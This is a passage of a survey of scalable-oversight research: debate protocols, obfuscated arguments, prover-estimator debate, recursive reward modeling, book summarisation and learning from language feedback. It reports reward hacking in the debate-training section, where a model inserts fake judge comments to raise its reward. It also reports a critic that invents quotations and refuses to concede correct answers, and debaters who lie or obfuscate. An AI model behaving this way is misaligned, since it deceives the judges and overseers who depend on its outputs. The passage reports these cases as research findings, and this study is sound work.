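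Most of the improvement therefore depended on making the liar commit to one wrong digit. An honest player who knows that the liar is arguing for an 8 can choose pixels that rule out an 8, while random pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. When the liar could change its answer, the honest player won only 51.0 per cent of the four-pixel games in which it moved first.

When the liar had to commit to a label, the lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 is a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player wasn't allowed to reveal one.

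### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting.

"AI safety via debate" describes a debate game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. An honest player might point to a small rectangle and say that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, says it's a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and if there isn't, the liar needs another story to explain why. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, so the honest player needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once everyone knew how to play,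 though they hadn't run a formal experiment.

"AI safety via debate" also lists reasons for doubt. Judges may stick with what they already believed. Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, but a debate examines only one line of argument. Training could also cycle, with agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then losing to the next agent that lies. Finally, training a very capable system to be convincing seems close to training it to deceive. The paper replies to this last worry that no agent is assigned the false side, and that the opponent is rewarded for exposing deception. Rewarding both agents for honesty wouldn't be safer, because they could agree on the same lie.

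### When the debate is too short

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of when the truth wins. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't account for the debaters choosing which ones to reveal. If each debater can make N arguments and the answer depends on at most N features, the truth wins, because an honest debater alone can reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

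Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge initially gives each condition a 50 per cent chance. All ten do hold, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater shows that five of the conditions hold, and the dishonest one talks about something else. The judge now gives the claim a 1 in 32 chance of being true.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an obscure problem that looks fatal but has an equally obscure solution. The honest debater has to spend a turn explaining the solution, and the dishonest debater then raises another problem. In other debates, the judge sides with whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by reversing the order of the speakers. If that changes the result much, the debate probably doesn't reliably favor the true answer.

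Unlike in the original game, debaters in this model can't make general claims and then be held to them. Kovařík and Carey thought such commitments were probably critical to debate's success, which fits the results on handwritten digits.

### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI researchers tried the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which hasn't seen the later part of the debate and so can't adjust its answers to fit.

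In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, but neither knows where the error is. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is correct.

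Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors anyway, and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but an honest debater could factor the number if they could always say which.

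Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool anyone, since a judge could learn to recognise it. In physics, however, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater repeatedly picks a claim that sounds relevant, would support the false answer, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After enough of these, several of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which. Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. One of theirs had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out.

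This undermines the comparison with PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly only those conclusions whose whole argument the debater could write out and have checked. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified that way. For example, an experienced physicist may know the answer to a problem from having solved hundreds of similar ones, but be unable to break that knowledge into steps a layperson can verify. The same difficulty affects iterated amplification, because a person can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

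### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later protocol that shifts responsibility for finding the error to Alice, the prover. Alice divides an argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

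In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each half of Alice's claim a probability of 50 per cent. Alice knows no better than Bob where the factors are, so she can't reliably say which probability is wrong. Bob wins without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, on average, with computing power comparable to Alice's.

An honest Alice has a harder time. Suppose a correct proof needs 1,000 independent steps, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99.9 per cent. The chance that they are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, although Bob has hardly questioned any of them. To be sure of winning, Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. In software, Alice might supply so many tests that the code would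 still look reliable if Bob doubted each one a little.

If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard that as an error on the safe side. But the protocol then gives no way to learn the truth in such cases, and nobody knows how many important questions they include. The guarantee is also a theorem about idealised players. (An early version of the theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which a revision corrected.)

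### Can debate help a weaker judge?

Most tests of debate in natural language came after constitutional AI, and their results were mixed. According to a summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), short debates between people about a text did not improve judges' accuracy in 2022. Later experiments found gains when debaters could see information hidden from the judge, but the gains were less consistent when they couldn't.

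In two studies from 2026, the judge had access to the same information as the debaters but was less capable, and the results suggest different conclusions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the solution defends it and there is no critic.

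They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions on a scale of 0 to 100, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
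| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance. In the three successful pairs, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

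*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate (p = 0.028), but stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

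Weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings. When the researchers didn't give the models a mistaken view in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that might be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn. A score of 57.6 per cent is also only 7.6 points better than guessing. Pooling people's votes and giving confident votes more weight raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, which provides no real evidence for it.

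The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A model can check a critic's objection by running through a piece of code or testing a rule against a puzzle, but it can't check a claim about the history of supersonic flight by reasoning alone. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could also agree with a correct solution, whereas one of the debaters in the other study always had to defend a falsehood. Neither study trained its debaters, so neither can show whether competition would make debaters more honest or just more persuasive.

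### Training with an opponent

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained models to debate and compared this with a form of RLAIF. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique before the judge votes. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. A single model learns both roles. Neither its training nor the judge uses the true answers, which serve only to measure accuracy.

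Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy first rose and then fell. Alice had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak without Bob was 72.6 per cent, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Avoiding the later decline probably matters more, since developers who lack true answers can't tell when to stop training.

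Bob was rewarded for persuading the judge, so a false objection earned the same reward as a true one if it worked. In early experiments, Bob learned to win almost every debate with very long critiques, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, though the limit also stops Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. They had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating Alice overrode the instruction, and by the end of training Bob rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

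### A critic with nothing to win

The 2018 paper suggested two ideas that later appeared in constitutional AI. Irving and colleagues imagined one system that both gives answers and points out their flaws. They also expected that having people judge every debate would take too much time, so they proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it for most debates. People would still judge some debates, partly to check the predictor.

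Like debate, Constitutional AI searches for flaws in answers, but it has no opponent, no zero-sum reward, and no human verdict on harm. Bai and colleagues still found that answers became less harmful when the model critiqued them before revising them than when it revised them directly. But the flaws were easy to find, because the instruction told the model to look for harm, and the harm was obvious in replies such as one recommending an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

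An opponent matters more when the flaw is hard to find. Bob loses reward by missing a mistake when pointing it out would have convinced the judge, and training makes Bob better at finding such mistakes as Alice gets better at avoiding or hiding them. Constitutional AI doesn't reward its critic for finding a real flaw or penalize it for missing one. It also doesn't penalize pointless objections, such as the complaint that a warning about shoplifting might be too intense for young children, because no opponent disputes them and the next revision incorporates them.

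Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this difference. In their preliminary experiments, using critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic. This suggests that competition, not just criticism, protected the judge. But the result may not transfer to Anthropic's critics, which helped rewrite harmful answers rather than advise a judge on mathematics.

The lack of an opponent may have mattered more in the second stage of constitutional AI, where the assistant is trained to maximize a score. When an over-trained assistant added the same reassurance to every reply, the training process included no opponent to point out that the reassurance was empty. An adversarial critic would have had an incentive to do so, but also to attack good replies, and it is harder to settle whether a reply is too preachy or too harsh than whether a sum is correct.

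An opponent also wouldn't have caught mistakes that both copies of a model share, since the opponent can't raise an objection it doesn't know. A human judge might recognize such a mistake, but only if the debate gives them a reason to look for it.

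## Recursive reward modeling

A judge can also get help from a model that isn't arguing for a side. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that people train an AI agent with a reward model, use that agent to help them judge a more capable agent, and repeat the process. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, called this recursive reward modeling. They meant it for tasks whose results a person can't assess alone, such as writing a program in machine code or releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear.

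Recursive reward modeling trains a series of agents, A1, A2 and so on. The user trains A1 with ordinary human feedback on a task simple enough to judge unaided. After that, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate what agent A(k) does. A(k−1) might summarise a large amount of data, solve a subproblem for the user, or interpret A(k)'s internal workings. Helping with the evaluation has to be a simpler and narrower task than the one A(k) is learning, or the user gains nothing by training A(k−1) first.

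### A novel and its reviewers

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Feedback for such an agent is very expensive, because the user has to read an entire novel before giving any. Leike and colleagues leave the form of the feedback open. If the user gives it by comparing pairs, training could go like this:

1. The user decides which aspects of a novel to assess, such as the plot, the spelling and grammar, the development of the characters, and the flow of the prose.
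2. The helper, A1, learns to report on these aspects. The user compares pairs of reports, for example two plot summaries of a story the user knows, and a reward model learns to predict the user's choices.
3. The author, A2, writes two novels, and A1 reports on both.
4. The user reads the reports, looks up any passages that seem doubtful, and decides which novel is better.
5. Another reward model learns to predict these decisions, and A2 trains to raise its score.

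Human judgement enters in steps 1, 2 and 4. A1 influences what the user knows about the two novels, but the user decides whether good prose makes up for a dull plot.

In step 1, the user can easily overlook some aspect of the result, which A2 might then optimise in an arbitrary direction. The list above doesn't cover originality, for instance, so A2 could do well by copying an existing novel. Leike and colleagues hoped that the method could help here too, with one agent proposing a list of aspects and another pointing out what the list leaves out.

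### What the next agent learns

Leike and colleagues describe their proposal as a kind of iterated amplification in which the new agent learns from reward instead of imitation. In the 2018 experiments on amplification, the team had to produce an answer because X learned by reproducing it. In recursive reward modeling, the team only has to judge a result, so A2 can find ways of writing that neither the user nor A1 would have thought of.

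According to Hubinger, a model that pursues a learned reward isn't limited to ideas that people would produce, and it can also learn long-term strategies. But unlike HCH, which consists entirely of people, the corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models, each trained on its own reward. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether this tree would be aligned. If the models had different preferences about the final output, they might even compete for control of it.

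Recursive reward modeling differs from debate in how it rewards the helper. A1's reward depends on how useful the user finds its help, so unlike a debater, A1 has no incentive to make a good novel look bad. But it also has less incentive to search for hidden flaws, since a user who doesn't know about a flaw can't mark A1 down for missing it. The two ideas can be combined, and Leike and colleagues mention that the agents could be copies of one model that play against each other.

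### Is judging easier than producing?

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts from labelled examples, such as how cats and dogs differ in appearance. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Otherwise, helping to evaluate A(k) would be no simpler than A(k)'s own task.

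They say the second assumption does not hold for yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone asks whether a driver can visit each of 50 towns exactly once and return to the start, using only the roads on a map. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct can also answer the question, so evaluating the answer is no easier than working it out.

They fix this by also asking for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. If the agent answers "yes" and lists the towns in order, the user can follow the route on the map. This works less well if the correct answer is "no". There is no known type of explanation that is always short and proves that no such route exists, so the user might have to rule out an enormous number of routes.

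The exception applies to the feedback model in constitutional AI, which only chooses between (A) and (B). To check a choice, a person has to repeat the whole task by reading both answers and choosing between them. The version that reasons in writing explains its choices, but the training procedure had no step for a person to check the explanations.

There is some direct evidence on how much easier judging is. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated how long people needed for short passages from books:

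| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading the passage | 2.5 |
| Writing a summary of it | 4 |
| Choosing the better of two summaries | 1.5 |

Including reading time, a single comparison therefore took 4 minutes and writing a summary took 6.5. When people compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, the average fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The comparisons were also good training data. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 human summaries and about 10,000 comparisons wrote significantly better summaries than one trained on 20,000 human summaries. These results support the second assumption for passages that people could have summarised themselves, but they can't show that judging a task stays easier than doing it when people can't do it at all.

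*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the assumption and hypothesises that criticising a critique is easier than writing one. Its experiments included people judging other people's work, people judging AI output on tasks where AI outperforms the average person, and AI systems judging AI output. The paper reports that the results support the hypothesis. If that holds generally, people could supervise work they can't assess directly by judging the last critique in a chain. They would still depend on an earlier critique to mention the flaw that matters.

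### Do errors accumulate?

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. The numbers below are invented to show what the answer depends on. Suppose the user misjudges 2 per cent of results even with faultless help. The user reads four reports on each result, and each wrong report has a probability s of making the verdict wrong. If every agent makes mistakes as often as the judgements that trained it, the error rate is roughly

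error(k) = 2% + 4 × s × error(k − 1)

| s | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 1/4 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 3/8 | 2% | 5% | 9.5% | 16.3% | 26.4% |

In the first row, the error rate never exceeds 4 per cent, no matter how many agents follow. In the last row, each increase is larger than the one before. The formula slightly overstates the highest figures because it counts a verdict twice if two wrong reports affect it. With four reports, errors level off only if s is below 1/4, and a user who relies on more reports needs a lower s.

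Leike and colleagues suggested using ensembles of helpers, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If the total error stays bounded and reward modeling produces aligned agents, they think one can argue by induction that the whole series is safe, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent enables the user to train another.

### Summarising books

Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran the first large test of this family of methods. They describe their work as a version of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarise books, mostly fiction, with an average length of over 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program split each book into about 200 pieces. One model then wrote all the summaries, level by level:

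| Level | What the model summarises | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 |
| 2 and above | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 |

Most books needed three levels of summaries above the text. The model also received its own summaries of earlier parts, so that each new summary would continue the story.

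Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of model-written summaries for RLHF. Above level 0, they judged a summary only against the lower-level summaries it condensed, which saved a great deal of time because they didn't have to go back to the book. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time they spent on about 100,000 labels, labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

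For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 per cent a 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events or confused the characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

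Ratings for whole books were much lower than ratings for any single step, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model's excerpt included too little of the chapter to make this clear, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Under the labelling rules, a labeller at the next level would have had to accept the proposal as a fact and penalise a summary that mentioned a dance. In the illustration above, s is close to 1 for a mistake like this, because the person judging can't look anything up. Wu and colleagues thought access to the original text might have helped, but it would have made the labelling harder, and their models couldn't process enough text at once.

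The results provide little evidence that training on more than one level of assistance helps. A model trained only on the first dozen or so pieces of each book and the level-1 summary that combines them did about as well as one trained on every level. The last of the large models trained on every level was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why and didn't rule out a bug. Higher levels may have been harder because labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

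The experiment also left out several parts of the 2018 proposal. A fixed program split up the task, so the experiment didn't test whether a person or a model can choose the right parts. Labellers rewarded lower-level summaries for being good summaries, not for helping someone judge the next level. Finally, people could evaluate the finished product by spending half a day on a book. This made the final test possible, but it means that the experiment addressed the time human judgement takes rather than the limits of what people can judge.

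### Rewards that depend on an instruction

Leike and colleagues suggest ways to improve reward models, including making the reward depend on a natural-language instruction. One reward model could then serve many tasks, and people could read what it was supposed to reward. The instruction would also have its own channel, making it easier to protect than instructions that reach the agent through its environment.

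Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had tried this in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), using a simple grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks. The main experiment used 990 instructions, such as "put a red circle above a blue square", written in a formal notation. The reward model receives an instruction and a picture of the grid and estimates the probability that the picture shows the instruction carried out. The agent earns a reward of 1 if this probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

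The reward model learned the meaning of "above" from examples instead of having it programmed in. Each correct example paired an instruction with a picture of the finished arrangement, and the wrong examples came from the agent's own attempts. Once the agent started to succeed, its successes were therefore also treated as wrong examples. To solve this problem, the researchers ranked the agent's pictures by D, discarded the top 75 per cent, and trained the reward model on the rest.

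The agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent for the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward. When the researchers held back a tenth of the instructions during training, the agent did equally well on those. When they made red squares impossible to move, success on instructions involving those squares fell from 98 to 52 per cent. It rose to 69.3 per cent after more training with the old reward model, which was still useful when the agent had to find a new way to carry out an instruction.

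In a harder task, the agent had to build named shapes from four blocks. The researchers wrote no reward function and judged the results by eye, using the best of ten training runs. The agent built the right shape 92 per cent of the time when the grid contained only those four blocks, but 24 per cent when it also contained four blocks of another colour.

The reward model learned the words in its instructions only from the examples. In the main task, the best results took more than 100,000 examples, while 8,000 gave a success rate of 60 per cent. The model could handle a new combination of "red", "circle" and "above", but it could not have interpreted "polite". Leike and colleagues thought that aligning an agent might take much less feedback if it had already learned concepts such as fairness while becoming good at other things. Constitutional AI benefits from something like this, since its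 feedback model has already learned the word "polite" in pretraining.

The grid world's reward model takes the instruction as input each time it computes a reward, so a new instruction changes the reward immediately. In this respect it goes further than constitutional AI, where a new principle changes the reward only after Anthropic has generated new comparisons and trained a new preference model.

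### Whose intentions?

Leike and colleagues deal only with aligning one agent to one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They call these questions the "preference payload" and claim that their approach is compatible with any ethical view or legal framework, as long as people can supply enough feedback.

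That is a reasonable way to narrow a technical problem, but training an assistant to be harmless requires answering the questions it leaves out. A user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi has a clear intention, and an agent aligned only to that user would help. The reason to refuse has to come from someone else. In RLHF it comes from crowdworkers, whose views on when to refuse are implicit in thousands of comparisons. Whoever writes a constitution has to put at least the outline of an answer into words. Wu and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that deciding what makes a good summary is relatively straightforward, but defining good behaviour is harder on tasks where people disagree.

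### Who gives the verdict?

In recursive reward modeling, models supply information and a person makes the judgments. Constitutional AI reverses these roles for harmlessness, with people writing principles in advance and a model making each judgment. Leike and colleagues expected the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation with each new agent and to leave more details to systems the user had come to trust, but the reward would still come from the user's feedback.

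Anthropic could have tried one level of recursive reward modeling with the models it had. Its helpful assistant already wrote critiques, so crowdworkers could have read a critique of each answer before deciding which answer was less harmful. Humans would still have made the final judgment, but Anthropic would still have had to pay for their labels. Critiques would have been most useful for catching harm that a crowdworker might overlook, such as a wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice.

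*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) puts the recursive form into practice with a model as the judge. A single model learns to split a task into subtasks, solve them and evaluate the solutions, and the paper presents evidence that each of these abilities needs its own training signal. To evaluate a subtask, the model writes a rubric, a set of scoring criteria, and training favours rubrics whose rankings agree with verified outcomes. These outcomes fill part of the role that Leike and colleagues gave to the user, since they tie the model's judgements to something other than its own opinion. Nobody can verify in this way that a novel is good or that a refusal is too preachy, so a judge of such things has to get its standard from people, through their choices or what they write down.

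## Learning from feedback and advice in ordinary language

When people compare two answers, they usually know why they prefer one, but the comparison doesn't record the reason. Natural-language feedback records it in ordinary words, as a comment on something a system has already done, such as "you got the date wrong". An instruction is also in words but comes before the system acts. A label gives the right answer or category without a reason, and a score only rates the answer with a number.

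Suppose a program reads that Mary went to the hallway, John went to the bathroom, and Mary then went to the kitchen. Someone asks where Mary is, and the program picks "hallway" from six possible rooms. Here are four ways to correct it:

| Correction | Example | What the program can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 | This answer is wrong, which leaves five rooms |
| Label | "Kitchen" | The right answer to this question, but not how to find it |
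| Feedback | "No, she was in the hallway at first, but then she went to the kitchen" | The right answer, the mistake, and a clue about how to read other stories |
| Instruction for next time | "Use the last sentence that mentions the person" | A rule for all such stories, but nothing about this answer |

If all six rooms were equally likely beforehand, the score provides log₂(6/5), or about 0.26 bits, and the label provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The feedback in ordinary language contains more information than the label, but only for a program that can interpret it. Unlike a score or a label, a sentence can't go straight into a loss function. Researchers before 2022 found several ways around this problem.

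### Advice in a formal language

McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a hypothetical program called the Advice Taker, which he had presented at a symposium in November 1958. A progress note by McCarthy and Minsky describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A user could state a fact, such as "the bridge is closed", and the program would have to work out what to do about it, instead of always being given an order such as "take the other road".

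*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a learning agent that takes occasional suggestions from an observer, who watches it and writes them in a simple programming language. The agent is a neural network that estimates the expected reward of each action, and each suggestion becomes part of this network.

For example, the observer might advise the agent to move east if an enemy is nearby to the west. The network then needs a unit that switches on when an enemy is there and adds, say, 0.5 to the estimated value of moving east. If the estimates were 0.2 for moving east and 0.4 for staying put, the agent will now move east. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues, so training reduces the 0.5 if moving east keeps turning out badly.

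Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice given at any stage of training significantly increased the agent's expected reward, and that further advice could increase it again. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used advice to carry knowledge from one task to a related one. They designed their methods to speed up learning with useful knowledge without letting misleading knowledge slow it down.

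This kind of advice changes behaviour without labelled examples, which is also why written principles are attractive. But the observer has to write the advice as a small program, and can only mention things the language has terms for.

### Learning from a teacher's replies

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) tested whether a program could learn from what a teacher says in conversation. The program answers questions about short stories like the one about Mary, and a teacher replies. Weston set up ten versions of this exchange. Depending on the version, the teacher may say only whether the answer was right, or respond to a wrong answer with a hint, the correct answer, or a fact the program overlooked. In most versions, right answers also earn a reward outside the conversation, comparable to a nod.

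The simplest way to learn from these conversations is to imitate the rewarded answers and discard the rest, but this ignores everything the teacher says. Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains a network to predict the teacher's reply:

1. The network reads the story and the question and gives every possible answer a probability p.
2. It combines these probabilities with the answer that the learner actually gave.
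3. It uses the result to predict what the teacher will say.
4. Training corrects the prediction, and in doing so also corrects the probabilities from step 1.

Step 2 works because of how the network combines the two. If y is the vector that represents an answer and β is a vector that marks the learner's choice, the formula simplifies to

result = Σ pᵢyᵢ + p(learner's answer) × β

Suppose the learner said "hallway" and the network gives "hallway" a probability of 0.9. The result then contains a lot of β, as it does for correct answers, so the network predicts a "yes". But the teacher says the answer is "kitchen". To predict that reply, the network has to lower the probability of "hallway" and raise that of "kitchen". After training, Weston removed the layers that predict replies and used the probabilities from step 1 to answer new questions.

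A fixed procedure generated the learner's answers and was right 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions after training on 1,000 questions in the 1 per cent case.

| Teacher's response to a wrong answer | Imitating rewarded answers | Forward prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 91 | 30 | 96 |
| "No" and a hint | 90 | 66 | 100 |
| "No" and the correct answer | 92 | 99 | 98 |
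| "No" and the overlooked fact | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| "No" and the correct answer, with no rewards for right answers | 29 | 99 | 99 |

Forward prediction did badly when the teacher said only "no", and almost perfectly when the teacher gave the correct answer or the fact behind it. It didn't need rewards, although without them the network has no signal that "yes" is better than "no". Weston's explanation is that predicting which of the two the teacher will say requires knowing the right answer.

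Forward prediction was fragile in other ways. It scored only 21 per cent when the learner had to ask for help before the teacher gave the correct answer, because the correction no longer came straight after the question. It also worked better when the learner's wrong answers were spread evenly over the rooms. In the yes-or-no version with a learner that was right half the time, accuracy fell from 93 to 68 per cent when half of the wrong answers were fixed as "bathroom". On a much larger set of questions about films, forward prediction without rewards reached 58 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a network that imitated an expert.

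Weston's teacher was also a script with six ways of saying "yes" and six of saying "no", and the network learned from recorded answers that it hadn't given itself. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applies forward prediction in an online setting, where the learner updates its model as the teacher's feedback comes in. If the feedback in this setting was too heavily positive or negative, the model could end up making the same prediction for every input, so the training had to balance the two.

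### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that collects training examples from the people it talks to. A classifier reads each message from the person and estimates how satisfied they are, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the conversation continues and the message becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" It then learns to predict the person's answer from the conversation that led up to the mistake.

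Crowdworkers acted as the users. In a sample of 200 of their answers, 53 per cent could have served as replies word for word. Others contained a suggested reply, listed several options, or gave an order such as "answer the question about having children!" The researchers used all the answers without cleaning them up, because they reasoned that predicting even an awkward answer takes much of the same understanding as holding a conversation.

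The chatbots had to pick from a list of 20 replies the one that a person had given. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of chatbots that started with a small or a large number of examples from conversations between people.

| Training data | 20,000 examples | 131,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between people | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4 | 45.0 |
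| Plus 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Plus both | 39.7 | 46.3 |
| Plus 32,000 of the chatbot's own replies that the classifier rated as satisfactory | 22.7 | 40.4 |

On average, 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Hancock and colleagues say this is because each piece of feedback addresses a mistake the chatbot has made. Feedback on a newer version of the chatbot was also more useful than feedback on an older one, but only by 0.4 points.

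The last row shows how badly a model can do when it trains on its own output. Training only on the replies that seemed to satisfy people lowered accuracy less than training on all of them, but accuracy still fell well below the starting point. Anthropic also trained on a model's own answers, but only after the model had revised them. The satisfaction classifier could leave out bad replies but couldn't improve any.

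The classifier worked well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 with 1,000 rated examples on a measure that penalises both missed complaints and false alarms. Asking for feedback whenever the chatbot was unsure of its reply scored at most 0.56, partly because the chatbot could be unsure which of several good replies to choose without making a mistake. But the classifier had the advantage of seeing the user's reaction, such as "What are you talking about?", which a critic in constitutional AI doesn't have. It only had to detect that the user was dissatisfied, and the user then explained what was wrong.

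### Explanations that label thousands of examples

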